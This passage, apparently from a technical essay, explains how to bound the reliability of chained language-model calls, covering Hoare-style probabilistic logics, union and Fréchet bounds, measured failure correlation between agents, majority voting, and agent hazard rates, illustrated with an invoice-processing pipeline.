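from ⊢β1 C1 : P ⇒ M and ⊢β2 C2 : M ⇒ Q, infer ⊢β1+β2 C1; C2 : P ⇒ Q

The conjunction rule does the same for two postconditions of one step:

from ⊢β1 C : P ⇒ Q1 and ⊢β2 C : P ⇒ Q2, infer ⊢β1+β2 C : P ⇒ Q1 and Q2

For a loop, one needs an invariant I, a condition that each round preserves with failure probability at most β. If the loop "while e do C" ends within k rounds, the rule gives:

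from ⊢β C : I ⇒ I, infer ⊢k·β while e do C : I ⇒ I and not e

Suppose a program processes 50 invoices in a loop, and each round writes a correct entry with probability at least 0.99. With the invariant "all entries so far are correct", the loop rule gives a probability of at most 50 · 0.01 = 0.5 that the batch contains an incorrect entry.

The number k must be fixed in advance. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018), which builds on aHL, describes the loops it can handle as those with a definite limit on the number of rounds. An agent that works until it considers a task finished has no such limit unless a programmer sets one. The rule also counts rounds that never happen. If the limit is 50 and the agent nearly always stops after three rounds, the rule still gives a failure probability of 0.5, even though the actual probability may be about 0.03.

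When a program branches, only one branch runs, so the bound on its failure probability is the largest of the branches' bounds, not their sum. If *extract* fails with probability at most 0.02 on any English invoice and at most 0.60 on any German one, the bound for an invoice in either language is 0.60.

Barthe and colleagues show that such proofs can be done in ordinary Hoare logic. We add to the program a variable that starts at 0 and increases at each random step by that step's β. In the invoice pipeline, the variable is 0.05 after *extract*, 0.07 after *record* and 0.10 after *draft*. An ordinary proof that the variable ends at no more than 0.10 then shows that the pipeline fails with probability at most 0.10.

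### Sum or product?

For two steps, the product of the success probabilities is

(1 − β1) · (1 − β2) = 1 − β1 − β2 + β1 · β2

so it exceeds the union bound's figure by β1 · β2. For a few reliable steps, the difference hardly matters. It becomes large in long chains, as these figures for steps with a success probability of 0.99 show:

| Steps | Product rule | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.90 |
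| 50 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 |

With 100 steps, the union bound no longer guarantees anything. The product rule gives a stronger guarantee whenever its assumptions hold. But the union bound still works for averages over the same invoices, where it coincides with the lower Fréchet bound, and for calls that share a hidden influence. In the example with the two model versions, the union bound correctly gives 0, while the product rule gives 0.25.

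The union bound can greatly overestimate the chance of failure if failures tend to occur together. If all 100 steps fail on the same 1% of invoices and succeed on the rest, the chain succeeds on 99%. *Error Credits* (2024), which develops another logic for such proofs, criticizes aHL for this.

Barthe and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of aHL: it doesn't support arguments from independence. Adding failure probabilities can't show, for example, that if a check rejects each of three independent attempts with probability 0.35, it rejects all three with probability about 0.043.

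The rules give these results for the invoice pipeline, with rates of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97:

| Rule | What one has to know | Probability of a correct entry and letter |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | A bound for each call from every state that satisfies its precondition | At least 0.903 |
| Union bound | The same, or averages over the same invoices | At least 0.90 |
| Fréchet bounds | Averages over the same invoices | Between 0.90 and 0.95 |
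| Chain rule | Each later call's rate on the invoices that the earlier calls got right | Exactly 0.92 in the example with 1,000 invoices |

### Keeping long chains reliable

One can keep the total failure probability below δ by dividing δ among the steps. Barthe and colleagues do this for programs with Laplace noise. A single draw of scale 1 stays within 3 of zero except with probability 0.05. To keep the same total over 100 draws, each draw may fail with probability 0.0005. The bound on each draw's distance from zero then grows from 3 to 7.6, so it is only about two and a half times as large for a hundred times as many draws.

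A programmer can't usually loosen the postcondition of *extract* like this, since a payment that is nearly right is still wrong. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) instead lowers the failure probability of each step by voting. Suppose there are at most A possible wrong outputs at each step, and the right output is more probable than any of them by at least γ. If the program asks the model m times and takes the most common output, the output is wrong with probability at most

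A · exp(−m · γ² / 2)

With nine possible wrong outputs, γ = 0.5 and a total failure probability of 0.05, this takes 51 replies per step for three steps and 79 for 100 steps, so the number grows slowly with the length of the chain. But the right output must be the most probable one in every correct state. If the model usually misreads the layout of an invoice, more votes make the wrong amount more likely to win.

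A check after each step can also help, within the limits that false acceptances set. Liu and colleagues consider N steps with up to R attempts each. At every correct history, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the accepted outputs are wrong. The probability that all the results are correct is then at least

[(1 − ρ^R) · (1 − α)]^N

The check from the earlier retry example had ρ = 0.35 and α = 0.123 for c = 0.6. With three attempts per call, each call returns a valid output with probability 0.839, and three calls in a row all do so with probability 0.59. Unlimited attempts raise this only to 0.67. For the pipeline to succeed with probability at least 0.95, α would have to be below 0.017 for three calls and below about 0.0005 for 100. Systems that can repair earlier errors may have a higher success probability than the formula gives.

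If the check is reliable, the probability of success also depends on where the program restarts. Suppose two calls each succeed with probability 0.5, independently on every attempt. Running the whole chain three times takes at most six calls and produces at least one fully correct run with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.578. Trying each call up to three times and keeping the first correct result also takes at most six calls, but succeeds with probability 0.875² = 0.766.

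Checking after every step, rather than only at the end, greatly reduces the number of calls a long chain needs. With 100 steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, a complete run is correct with probability 0.006, so a program that checks only at the end needs about 170 runs on average, or 17,000 calls. With a perfect check after every step, it needs about 105 calls.

### Several tests on one output

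The same questions arise for a single call whose postcondition has several parts. If three groups of tests each pass on 90% of invoices, Leoveanu-Condrei's shortcut of multiplying the pass rates gives 0.9³ = 0.729.

The groups test the same output, with no new draw between them, so the product rule doesn't justify this step. The Fréchet bounds do apply. The share of invoices that pass all three groups can be anywhere from 70%, if each group fails on a different tenth of the invoices, to 90%, if all three fail on the same tenth. The figure of 0.729 is close to the bottom of this range. The conjunction rule of aHL gives 0.7 if each 0.9 is a worst-case bound.

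Knowing how often two groups fail together narrows the range. Bensalem and colleagues propose a formula for this, which adds the probabilities of all three joint failures to the lower Fréchet bound:

p1 + p2 + p3 − 2 + P(F1 and F2) + P(F1 and F3) + P(F2 and F3)

Here F1, F2 and F3 are the failures of the three groups. The result is presented as a lower bound, but it is an upper bound. If all three groups fail on the same 10% of invoices, the formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, while the true rate is 0.9. The exact rate is the formula's result minus the probability that all three fail at once.

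Adding only two of the three joint failure probabilities gives a lower bound. An invoice on which all three groups fail then counts three times as a single failure and twice as a joint one, so the formula subtracts it once. Suppose each group fails on 10% of invoices and each pair fails together on 4%. The lower bound is 0.7 + 0.08 = 0.78, and the upper bound, which adds all three joint failures, is 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82. This range is much narrower than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the individual failure rates alone give.

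### A middle condition that is too weak

These rules help only if the first call's postcondition implies the second call's precondition. Suppose the postcondition of *extract* requires only a real calendar date and an amount that appears somewhere in the invoice, and *extract* satisfies it with probability 0.999. *Extract* can then satisfy it by returning a previous balance of €920 instead of the €1,840 now due. The triple for *record* doesn't cover that state, so it gives no probability to multiply by 0.999.

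We could repair the chain by requiring less of the later calls. The postcondition for *record* might require only that the entry schedules whatever amount the call receives, and the one for *draft* only that the letter quotes the same figure. If each of these triples also has a probability of 0.999, the product rule correctly gives 0.997 for the pipeline. But the pipeline's postcondition now requires only that the entry and the letter agree on an amount from the invoice, so a pipeline that paid €920 every time would satisfy it.

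A middle condition can also omit something that the next call needs. If a supplier bills in dollars, *extract* may return the right number, but *record* may schedule the payment in euros because its input doesn't specify the currency. Liu and colleagues point out that in mathematical reasoning, too, a correct intermediate answer may leave out an assumption that the next step depends on. Adding the currency to the output of *extract* and to M fixes the invoice problem, but *extract* must then be measured again because it now has three fields to get right.

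## Measured dependence between model calls

Multiplying the average success rates of two calls gives the probability that both succeed only if their successes are uncorrelated. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether this is true of pairs of agents. They used 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as calculating an order total, applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. One agent worked on the task and handed its output to a second. Ordinary code then checked whether each agent had fulfilled its contract, so no model judge could make the failures look related.

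The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a mid-sized open model. The second ran either Mistral Small, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each combination handled 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Both succeeded | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90.0% |
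| Ministral 8B | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79.4% |

The two Mistral Small agents failed on about 39% and 37% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%, but both failed on 36.3%.

The chain rule requires the second agent's success rate on the missions the first agent got right, which is 3,582 out of 3,634, or 98.6%. On the missions the first agent got wrong, the second succeeded only 8% of the time. The second agent's overall success rate, about 63%, is far from both.

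### Why the agents fail together

The first agent may pass a mistake on to the second, the agents may share weaknesses because they run the same model, or some missions may be hard for every model.

The second agent's success rate depends largely on whether the first agent passes on mistakes. A smaller test, with 1,901 missions of the same kinds, used xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. Grok 4.5 failed on 1.7% of missions. Mistral Small failed on 5.9%, compared with 37% when the first agent was also Mistral Small.

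But agents also fail together without a handoff. In another arrangement, three agents worked on each mission without seeing one another's output. Two of them always ran Mistral Small, and when at least one of these two failed a mission, both did 83–85% of the time. The temperature was 0.2 in every test, so a second call to the same model with the same mission probably often came close to repeating the first.

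Hard missions may explain some of the overlap between different models' failures. The missions came from six generators. If no model could solve any mission from two of these generators, and every model solved all the missions from the other four, any two models would fail on exactly the same missions.

Replacing the second model weakened the association between the agents' failures, as measured by the odds ratio. This is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio would be 1 for independent agents. It is about 790 for two Mistral Small agents, 130 when the second agent is Ministral and 110 when it is Gemma. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in failure rates than the share in the last column of the table. Ministral fails on half of all missions, often alone, which lowers that share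 even if the two models have similar weaknesses.

Using a different model instead of the same one reduced dependence by a statistically significant amount in all three arrangements tested. Comparisons of Ministral and Gemma gave conflicting results on different measures, so it made no consistent difference whether the different model came from the same company.

This is weak evidence about companies in general, because the study tested only one other model from the same company and one from a different company. Ministral is also weaker than Mistral Small, so it is hard to separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a worse one. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance but chose the odds ratio after seeing the data. On the measure they originally chose, the association was also stronger for two Mistral Small agents than for Mistral Small with Gemma.

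The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its lead author is affiliated with the company that develops the software it evaluates. It covers two fields of work and mostly uses mid-sized models that fail on more than a third of missions, so the 90% figure may not apply to better models. With Grok as the first agent, both agents failed on only 29% of the missions where at least one failed.

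### Which way the product errs

The two Mistral Small agents show how large the error can be, both for calls that must all succeed and for calls that back each other up:

| Result | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.381 | 0.597 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0.473 | 0.040 |
| Both fail | 0.146 | 0.363 |

A pipeline like the invoice pipeline succeeds only if every call succeeds. Multiplying the calls' average success rates gives 0.381, which underestimates the true success rate of 0.597.

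If one success is enough, assuming independence leads to the opposite error, an overestimate. It gives a probability of 1 − 0.146 = 0.854 that at least one agent succeeds, but the measured probability is 0.637, only slightly above the second agent's 0.63 alone.

Both errors come from the covariance of 0.216, which adds that amount to the probability that both calls succeed and to the probability that both fail.

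Bhardwaj and colleagues prove both results correctly for two agents, but their wording elsewhere is misleading. One of their registered hypotheses calls the product "anti-conservative" if the observed success rate is higher than the product, but the product is conservative in that case. They also advise against multiplying success rates because two agents in a row both fail more often than independence predicts. That is true, but the pipeline fails if either agent fails, and this happened on 40% of missions, compared with the 62% that independence predicts. The advice is still sensible because the product, 0.381, is a poor estimate of the observed success rate, 0.597, and because the product would be too high if the agents tended to fail on different missions.

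For the company with the invoices, the more dangerous error is overestimating how much a backup call helps. Suppose it runs *extract* twice on every invoice, each call fails on 5% of invoices, and a clerk can pick out the right reading if there is one. If the failures are independent, both readings are wrong on 0.25% of invoices. If instead both calls fail on 90% of the invoices where at least one fails, both readings are wrong on 4.7% of invoices, which is barely better than the 5% failure rate of a single call.

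### Voting when agents share mistakes

Majority voting has the same problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate an example with three agents that each succeed on 61% of missions. The majority fails with probability 0.34 if the agents' failures are independent, and about 0.37 if pairs of failures have roughly the measured association. A single agent fails with probability 0.39, so this association removes more than half of the benefit that voting would have under independence.

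Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim a much larger benefit. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells software for building agents. According to their paper, voting among up to 13 calls that each err 5% of the time reduces errors to 3.4 per million, a well-known standard in manufacturing. If the errors are independent and n is odd, the probability that most of n calls are wrong is

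P_ind = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), over all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n calls. With p = 0.05, this gives 0.12% for five calls and about one in a million for 13.

The paper also has a formula for correlated errors. With probability ρ, all the calls are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent:

P = (1 − ρ) · P_ind + ρ · p

Patel and colleagues report a correlation ρ of 0.42 between calls to the same model, and about 0.08 between models from different families. With ρ = 0.08, the second term is 0.08 · 0.05 = 0.004, however many calls are included in the vote. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. With ρ = 0.42, the same term gives 21,000 errors per million.

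Reaching 3.4 errors per million with 13 calls would require ρ to be below 0.00005. The paper instead puts the tolerable correlation at about 0.99, because its formula gives one minus the right value. Voting among different models would still be worthwhile in this example, since it would reduce errors from 5% to about 0.4%, but it can't correct the mistakes that all the models make together.

### A floor from joint measurements

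Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a method for finding a lower bound on the probability that all calls succeed, without assuming anything about how their failures are related. The lower Fréchet bound does this using only each call's success rate, but it is 0 for four calls with a success rate of 0.75 each. Bhardwaj and colleagues' method also uses measured rates of joint success.

If four agents have worked on the same missions, one first calculates how often each agent succeeded and how often both agents in each pair succeeded. This gives four single rates and six joint rates.

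These ten rates are estimated from a sample, so each needs a confidence interval. If each interval misses its true rate with a probability of at most 0.5%, then by the union bound all ten intervals contain their true rates with a probability of at least 95%.

Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 patterns. The method treats the probability of each pattern as an unknown, where the 16 unknowns can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each of the ten rates is a sum of some of these unknowns. For instance, the rate at which the first two agents both succeed is the sum of the probabilities of the four patterns in which they do. That sum must lie within the interval for that rate.

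Many sets of 16 probabilities satisfy all these conditions. The last step is to find the one in which the pattern "all four succeed" is least probable. This is a linear program, so standard software can find the exact minimum, which is the floor. If all the intervals contain the true rates, the true probabilities also satisfy the conditions, so the true success rate can't be below the floor.

The researchers applied the method to four Mistral Small agents and 717 missions. The ten rates gave a floor of 0.2455 for the rate at which all four agents succeeded. Including the joint success rates for the four groups of three agents raised the floor to 0.4116. The observed rate was 0.53.

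Most of the remaining gap comes from the small sample. If the measured rates were exact, the ten rates alone would put the success rate between 0.508 and 0.557, and all fourteen would put it between 0.527 and 0.534.

These data don't require the linear program, however. All four agents worked on the same missions, so one can count how often all of them succeeded, and an ordinary 95% lower bound from that count is about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prefer the direct count if the whole system has run. Their method is useful when it hasn't, for example if different teams have tested different pairs of calls on the same kind of input. It works only for small systems, because the number of patterns doubles with every agent and reaches about 10^15 for 50 agents.

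### When more data make a bound worse

Fitting a model of how the failures are related could give a higher floor. A common choice, the Gaussian one-factor model, assumes that a single hidden quantity, such as the difficulty of the mission, accounts for all the dependence between the agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if this assumption is wrong, collecting more data can make the bound less trustworthy.

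In one example, three agents each succeed on 60% of missions, and both agents in each pair succeed on 46.5%. The one-factor model with these rates implies that all three succeed on 39.2%, but under another distribution with the same single and pair rates, all three succeed on 33.0%.

The researchers simulated data from this second distribution, fitted the one-factor model and calculated a lower bound that should be correct 95% of the time. With 250 missions, the bound was at or below the true 33.0% in 36% of the simulations. With 2,000 missions, this fell to 1%, because the additional data narrowed the uncertainty around 39.2% instead of the true value. When the simulated data came from the one-factor model, the bound was correct in 94–96% of simulations.

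A test that uses only single and pair rates cannot distinguish the two cases. The floor from the linear program was correct in every simulation because it is the lowest value that any distribution with those rates allows.

### Confidence at every step

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that multiplying together an agent's reported confidence in each step can fail to predict whether the whole run will succeed. This can happen even if the confidence at each step is calibrated, meaning that steps with a reported confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time.

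Suppose an agent takes ten steps, reports 90% confidence in each, and gets each step right in 90% of runs, so it is calibrated at every step. The share of runs with every step right still depends on how the mistakes are distributed. It is 90% if all the mistakes fall in the same runs, 35% if they are independent, and zero if each step goes wrong in a different tenth of the runs.

The chain rule gives the correct probability that all steps are right, because it multiplies each step's success rate in runs where all earlier steps were right. A step's marginal success rate is its average over all runs. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from multiplying marginal rates instead. The bound depends on how strongly mistakes at different steps are correlated.

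They also measured four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that mistakes at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number.

Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, which can happen when errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that always reports 80% looks calibrated on average if it is right 90% of the time early in the run and 70% later. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration separately at several points along a run.

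### Do errors compound exponentially?

Patel and colleagues begin with a common argument about long tasks. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 1,000 steps without an error only 0.004% of the time. The calculation assumes that the success rate stays the same at every step and that a single error ruins the result.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents' results on METR's software tasks follow such a curve. The hazard rate is the rate at which an agent fails per minute of the time a skilled person needs, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent has a half-life like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon h, and the probability that it completes a task of length t is

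S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of the one-hour tasks and a quarter of the two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes, although he called the evidence "merely suggestive".

The formula predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's researchers found that it was four to six times shorter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Agents therefore do worse than the exponential curve predicts on tasks shorter than their half-life, and their success rate falls less steeply than the curve as tasks get longer.

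In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis after a new analysis of the data. He now thinks agents become less likely to fail per minute the further they get into a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the average risk of failure can fall over successive steps even if the risk within each task stays constant. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% risk, the average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most runs on hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks and the average risk is 3%. Retrying separated easy invoices from hard ones in the same way.

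Running each task more than once can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate within a task is constant, the probability that two one-hour runs both succeed equals the probability that a single two-hour run succeeds, because either way the agent has to get through two hours without failing. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first, so the probability that both short runs succeed is higher than the probability that the long run does.

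Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. The results suggested a rising rate for five leading models in an older data set and, with the same method, for three of five leading models in a newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, the results suggested a rising rate for none of ten models.

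The comparison assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent, the hazard rate will appear to rise. Zhao, the sole author of the preprint, concedes that one can't tell from these data which explanation is correct. Telling them apart would require varying the length of the same task, and Zhao refers to controlled experiments by Sinha and colleagues, among others.

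*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of generated tasks across 10,664 runs and compared three kinds of curve using Akaike's criterion. A geometric curve, which corresponds to the same success rate at every step, fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped at some threshold, and strong models were nearly perfect until they reached a critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. A constant success rate seems to be a reasonable approximation for many tasks of this kind, although the geometric curve fitting best of the three doesn't prove that the rate was exactly constant.

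A constant success rate per step is a fair first guess for some simple repetitive tasks, but nobody has shown that it holds for long tasks in general. The fall from 98.6% to 8% in the handoff experiment suggests that an uncorrected error can make the next step much less likely to succeed, although hard missions may account for part of that fall.

Agents can also correct their errors. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for their 2025 paper and found that newer models were much better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. An agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100 = 0.366 if it repairs none of its mistakes, but 0.999^100 = 0.905 if it notices and repairs nine out of ten before they do harm.

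## What a single probability leaves out

Morgan, McIver and Sanders (1999) attached probabilities to Hoare triples before Leoveanu-Condrei did. In *Probably Hoare?*, they write p ⊢ {pre} prog {post} to mean that the triple holds with probability at least p. They also give the product rule and acknowledge the appeal of building a whole calculus on such triples, but decide against it because two programs can satisfy exactly the same triples and still behave differently when each is followed by the same third program.

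### Two services with the same triples

The objection depends on unspecified choices, which have no probability, so a guarantee must hold however they turn out. For example, a provider may send a request to either of two model versions without saying how it decides. If one version succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, the caller can count on success with probability at least 0.6 and failure with probability at least 0.1. Morgan and colleagues see no problem with these figures not adding up to 1, since both are lower bounds.

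The problem appears in two small programs that they call "fair" and "unfair". Each sets x to A, B or C. The sign ⊓ stands for an unspecified choice and ½⊕ for the toss of a fair coin:

fair: x := A ⊓ (x := B ½⊕ x := C)
unfair: (x := A ⊓ x := B) ½⊕ (x := A ⊓ x := C)

In the fair program, the choice comes before the coin toss. In the unfair program, the coin toss comes first, so the choice can depend on how the coin landed.

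Suppose a provider runs two versions of *extract*. The older version always returns the right date but no amount (A). The newer version returns a correct reply (B) or a wrong one (C), each with probability ½. A fair service picks a version before running either. An unfair service always runs the newer version, then may replace its reply with the older version's.

To find the guaranteed probability of a postcondition, we assume the least favorable choice. For "the reply is not wrong", the fair service guarantees ½, because it may pick the newer version. The unfair service also guarantees ½, because it may keep every wrong reply, and half of the newer version's replies are wrong. The two services agree on all the other postconditions too:

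| Postcondition | Older version | Newer version | Guaranteed by fair | Guaranteed by unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = B | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x = C | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| x ≠ A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≠ B | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| x ≠ C | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose *record* then runs on the reply. It always writes a correct entry from B, never from C, and half the time from A, when it finds the amount in the invoice text. With the fair service, the entry is correct with probability ½ whichever version the provider picks. The unfair service might replace every correct reply with the older version's and keep every wrong one. The entry is then correct with probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼.

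Even if the provider isn't malicious, a badly designed filter could replace the wrong replies, and the guarantee has to cover that case because nobody has ruled it out.

The product rule is still sound here. With probability at least ½, the reply is not wrong, and from any such reply *record* succeeds with probability at least ½, so the rule gives a lower bound of ¼. This is the exact guarantee for the unfair service but only half the true guarantee for the fair one. No rule that uses only the table can give a better bound, because it would have to give the same bound for both services, and any bound above ¼ would be false for the unfair one.

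The triples lose the information needed to predict the result of every later composition. Morgan and colleagues compare this to chemistry. Weight is a useful description of chemicals because the weights of the ingredients determine the weight of the product, which isn't true of color.

The problem disappears if the provider makes its choices with known probabilities. Each service then has a single distribution over A, B and C, which determines how often *record* will succeed. Even then, the caller needs to know more than the probability of a correct reply.

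### Numbers in place of conditions

An expectation triple, {preExp} prog {postExp}, fixes this by moving the probability inside the triple. Both expressions assign a number to each state. The value of preExp before prog runs is a lower bound on the expected value of postExp afterward.

We can turn any condition into such a number by counting 1 where it holds and 0 where it doesn't. Morgan and colleagues write this number as the condition in square brackets. The bracketed triple then becomes

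{p × [pre]} prog {[post]}

If the starting state satisfies pre, the left side is p and the expected value of [post] is the probability that post holds at the end, so that probability is at least p. If the starting state violates pre, the left side is 0, which places no constraint on the probability of post. This is the worst-case reading of the bracketed number.

But postExp can take values other than 0 and 1. Morgan and colleagues use [x = A] + 2[x = B], which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Its guaranteed expected value is 1 for the fair program and ½ for the unfair one, so expectation triples can distinguish the two programs. Halving these values gives the success probabilities of *record* from above.

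They also found that for every choice of postExp, the fair program guarantees at least as much as the unfair one. A programmer can therefore replace the unfair service with the fair one anywhere without weakening any guarantee. The table of bracketed triples would also have allowed the opposite replacement, which is unsafe.

To chain two expectation triples, we only have to match the expressions in the middle:

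from {e} C1 {g} and {g} C2 {h}, infer {e} C1; C2 {h}

The function g is how much C2 can guarantee from each state C1 might end in. The first triple guarantees that the average of g is at least e.

Suppose that on every proper invoice *extract* returns a clean result with probability 0.8 and a partly wrong one with probability 0.2. *Record* then writes a correct entry with probability 0.99 from a clean result and 0.4 from a partly wrong one. The two triples are:

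{0.872 × [proper invoice]} extract {0.99 × [clean] + 0.4 × [partly wrong]}
{0.99 × [clean] + 0.4 × [partly wrong]} record {[correct entry]}

The number 0.872 comes from 0.8 · 0.99 + 0.2 · 0.4. The product rule with the single middle condition "clean" gives only 0.8 · 0.99 = 0.792, because it leaves out the partly wrong results that *record* repairs.

We could also get 0.872 by applying the product rule once for each kind of result and adding the two figures, since a result can't be both clean and partly wrong. This method doesn't work for the fair service, whose guaranteed probabilities for A and for B are both 0, so the sum is 0 even though *record* succeeds with probability ½.

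An expectation can also depend on the starting state. If *extract* succeeds with probability at least 0.98 on every English invoice and at least 0.40 on every German one, a single triple can include both figures:

{0.98 × [English invoice] + 0.40 × [German invoice]} extract {[date = D and amount = A]}

A single bracketed number would have to be 0.40 for both languages.

Morgan and colleagues give the example of a test for prime numbers. Each round of the test detects a composite number with probability at least ½ and never mistakes a prime for a composite. The program runs up to N rounds and answers "prime" if none of them detects a composite. Its answer is therefore always right for a prime, and right for a composite with probability at least 1 − 1/2^N. With 20 rounds, it gives the wrong answer for a composite less than once in a million runs.

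The proof goes round by round. Suppose the number is composite, n rounds remain, and no earlier round has revealed it. In the least favorable case, the next round reveals it with probability ½, and otherwise n − 1 rounds remain. The probability of a right answer is then

½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − 1/2^(n−1)) = 1 − 1/2^n

This has the same form as before the round, so it can serve as the loop's invariant. Morgan and colleagues think second-year undergraduates could learn to write proofs like this.

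### Earlier logics

Work on Hoare-style logics for programs that make random choices began about 20 years before their paper. In his 1979 Stanford thesis, Lyle Ramshaw used assertions about how often a program is in each state. That same year, Dexter Kozen published a mathematical account of what such programs mean. In 1983 he published a logic that uses real-valued functions instead of true-or-false conditions.

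Morgan and colleagues credit Kozen with the fundamental step, but his logic replaced unspecified choices with random ones. In their view, this separated the theory from ordinary program development, where a specification often leaves details open on purpose. In the mid-1990s, they had worked with Karen Seidel on a theory that allows both kinds of choice.

Other logics keep true-or-false conditions but let them describe the whole distribution over states. Kfoury's triples about random(2) and the 2018 logic of Barthe, Espitau and colleagues both work this way. The condition "B and C are equally likely" would distinguish Morgan and colleagues' two programs. It always holds after the fair program, since both probabilities are ½ or both are 0, but it can fail after the unfair one, which may produce B half the time and never C.

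### Error budgets inside a proof

*Error Credits*, by Aguirre and colleagues, presents Eris, a logic that works with failure probabilities instead. aHL attaches its failure probability to the whole triple, but Eris includes it in the pre- and postcondition. If a triple's precondition includes ε "error credits", the triple means that the program crashes or violates its postcondition with probability at most ε.

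In a proof, you can divide credits among the parts of a program or throw them away, but you can't copy them. If you hold a full credit, you can end the proof, because every program fails with probability at most 1.

The number of credits can depend on a value that the program has just computed. At a random draw, one assigns credits to each result so that their average equals the credits held before the draw. In the invoice case, the program needs 0.01 credits after a clean result and 0.6 after a partly wrong one, so it has to start with

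0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.128

which is 1 − 0.872. The sequence rule of aHL with "clean" as its middle condition needs 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21.

Averaging can also tighten the bound for loops. Suppose a batch is equally likely to contain any number of invoices from 0 to 50, and processing each one fails with probability at most 0.01. aHL's loop rule multiplies 0.01 by the maximum of 50 rounds, so its bound on the failure probability is 0.5. In Eris, 25 · 0.01 = 0.25 credits are enough, because a batch contains 25 invoices on average.

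A proof can also save credits for later. Suppose a program places ten entries at random in a table with 1,000 positions, and the proof must bound the probability that two entries land in the same position. The first entry can't collide with anything, while the tenth collides with probability up to 0.009. The bounds for the ten entries add up to 0.045, so the proof can require 0.0045 credits for each entry and save what the early entries don't need for the later ones. Another programmer can then use the table without knowing how full it is.

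One of Aguirre and colleagues' example programs returns true with probability 5/8, returns false with probability 1/4 and otherwise runs forever. Proving that it returns true requires 1/4 of a credit in Eris, which uses partial correctness, and 3/8 in their version for total correctness. They checked all their results in Coq, now called Rocq.

### A requirement for each value

*Verifying quantitative reliability for programs that execute on unreliable hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for hardware that sometimes makes mistakes. In Rely, reliability means the probability of producing the correct result, and a developer can set a separate requirement for each value that a function produces. An analysis verifies these requirements before the program runs by comparing the program with a specification of how reliable each hardware component is,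 but no language model comes with a similar specification for reading invoices.

For *extract*, the accounts department might require a reliability of 0.999 for the amount but only 0.98 for the date, because paying a day late usually does less harm than paying the wrong sum. Both fields are then right with probability at least 0.979, by the union bound. Someone who sees only the 0.979 can't tell that the amount is much more reliable than the date.

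### How bad a failure is and whether anyone notices

Carbin and colleagues were concerned with soft errors, hardware faults that silently corrupt a result. A model can also fail silently. Suppose two versions of *extract* are each right on 95% of invoices, so both have p = 0.95. On the other 5%, version A reports that it can't read the invoice, and version B returns a wrong amount that nobody notices. If having a clerk process an invoice costs €2 and an unnoticed error costs €50, version A's failures cost €10 per 100 invoices and version B's cost €250.

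An expectation triple can include these costs. Because it gives lower bounds, we count what the company saves compared with an unnoticed error. That is €50 for a valid output, €48 for a reported failure and nothing for an unnoticed error:

{v × [proper invoice]} extract {50 × [valid output] + 48 × [reported failure]}

If the 95% holds on every invoice, v is 49.9 for version A and 47.5 for version B.

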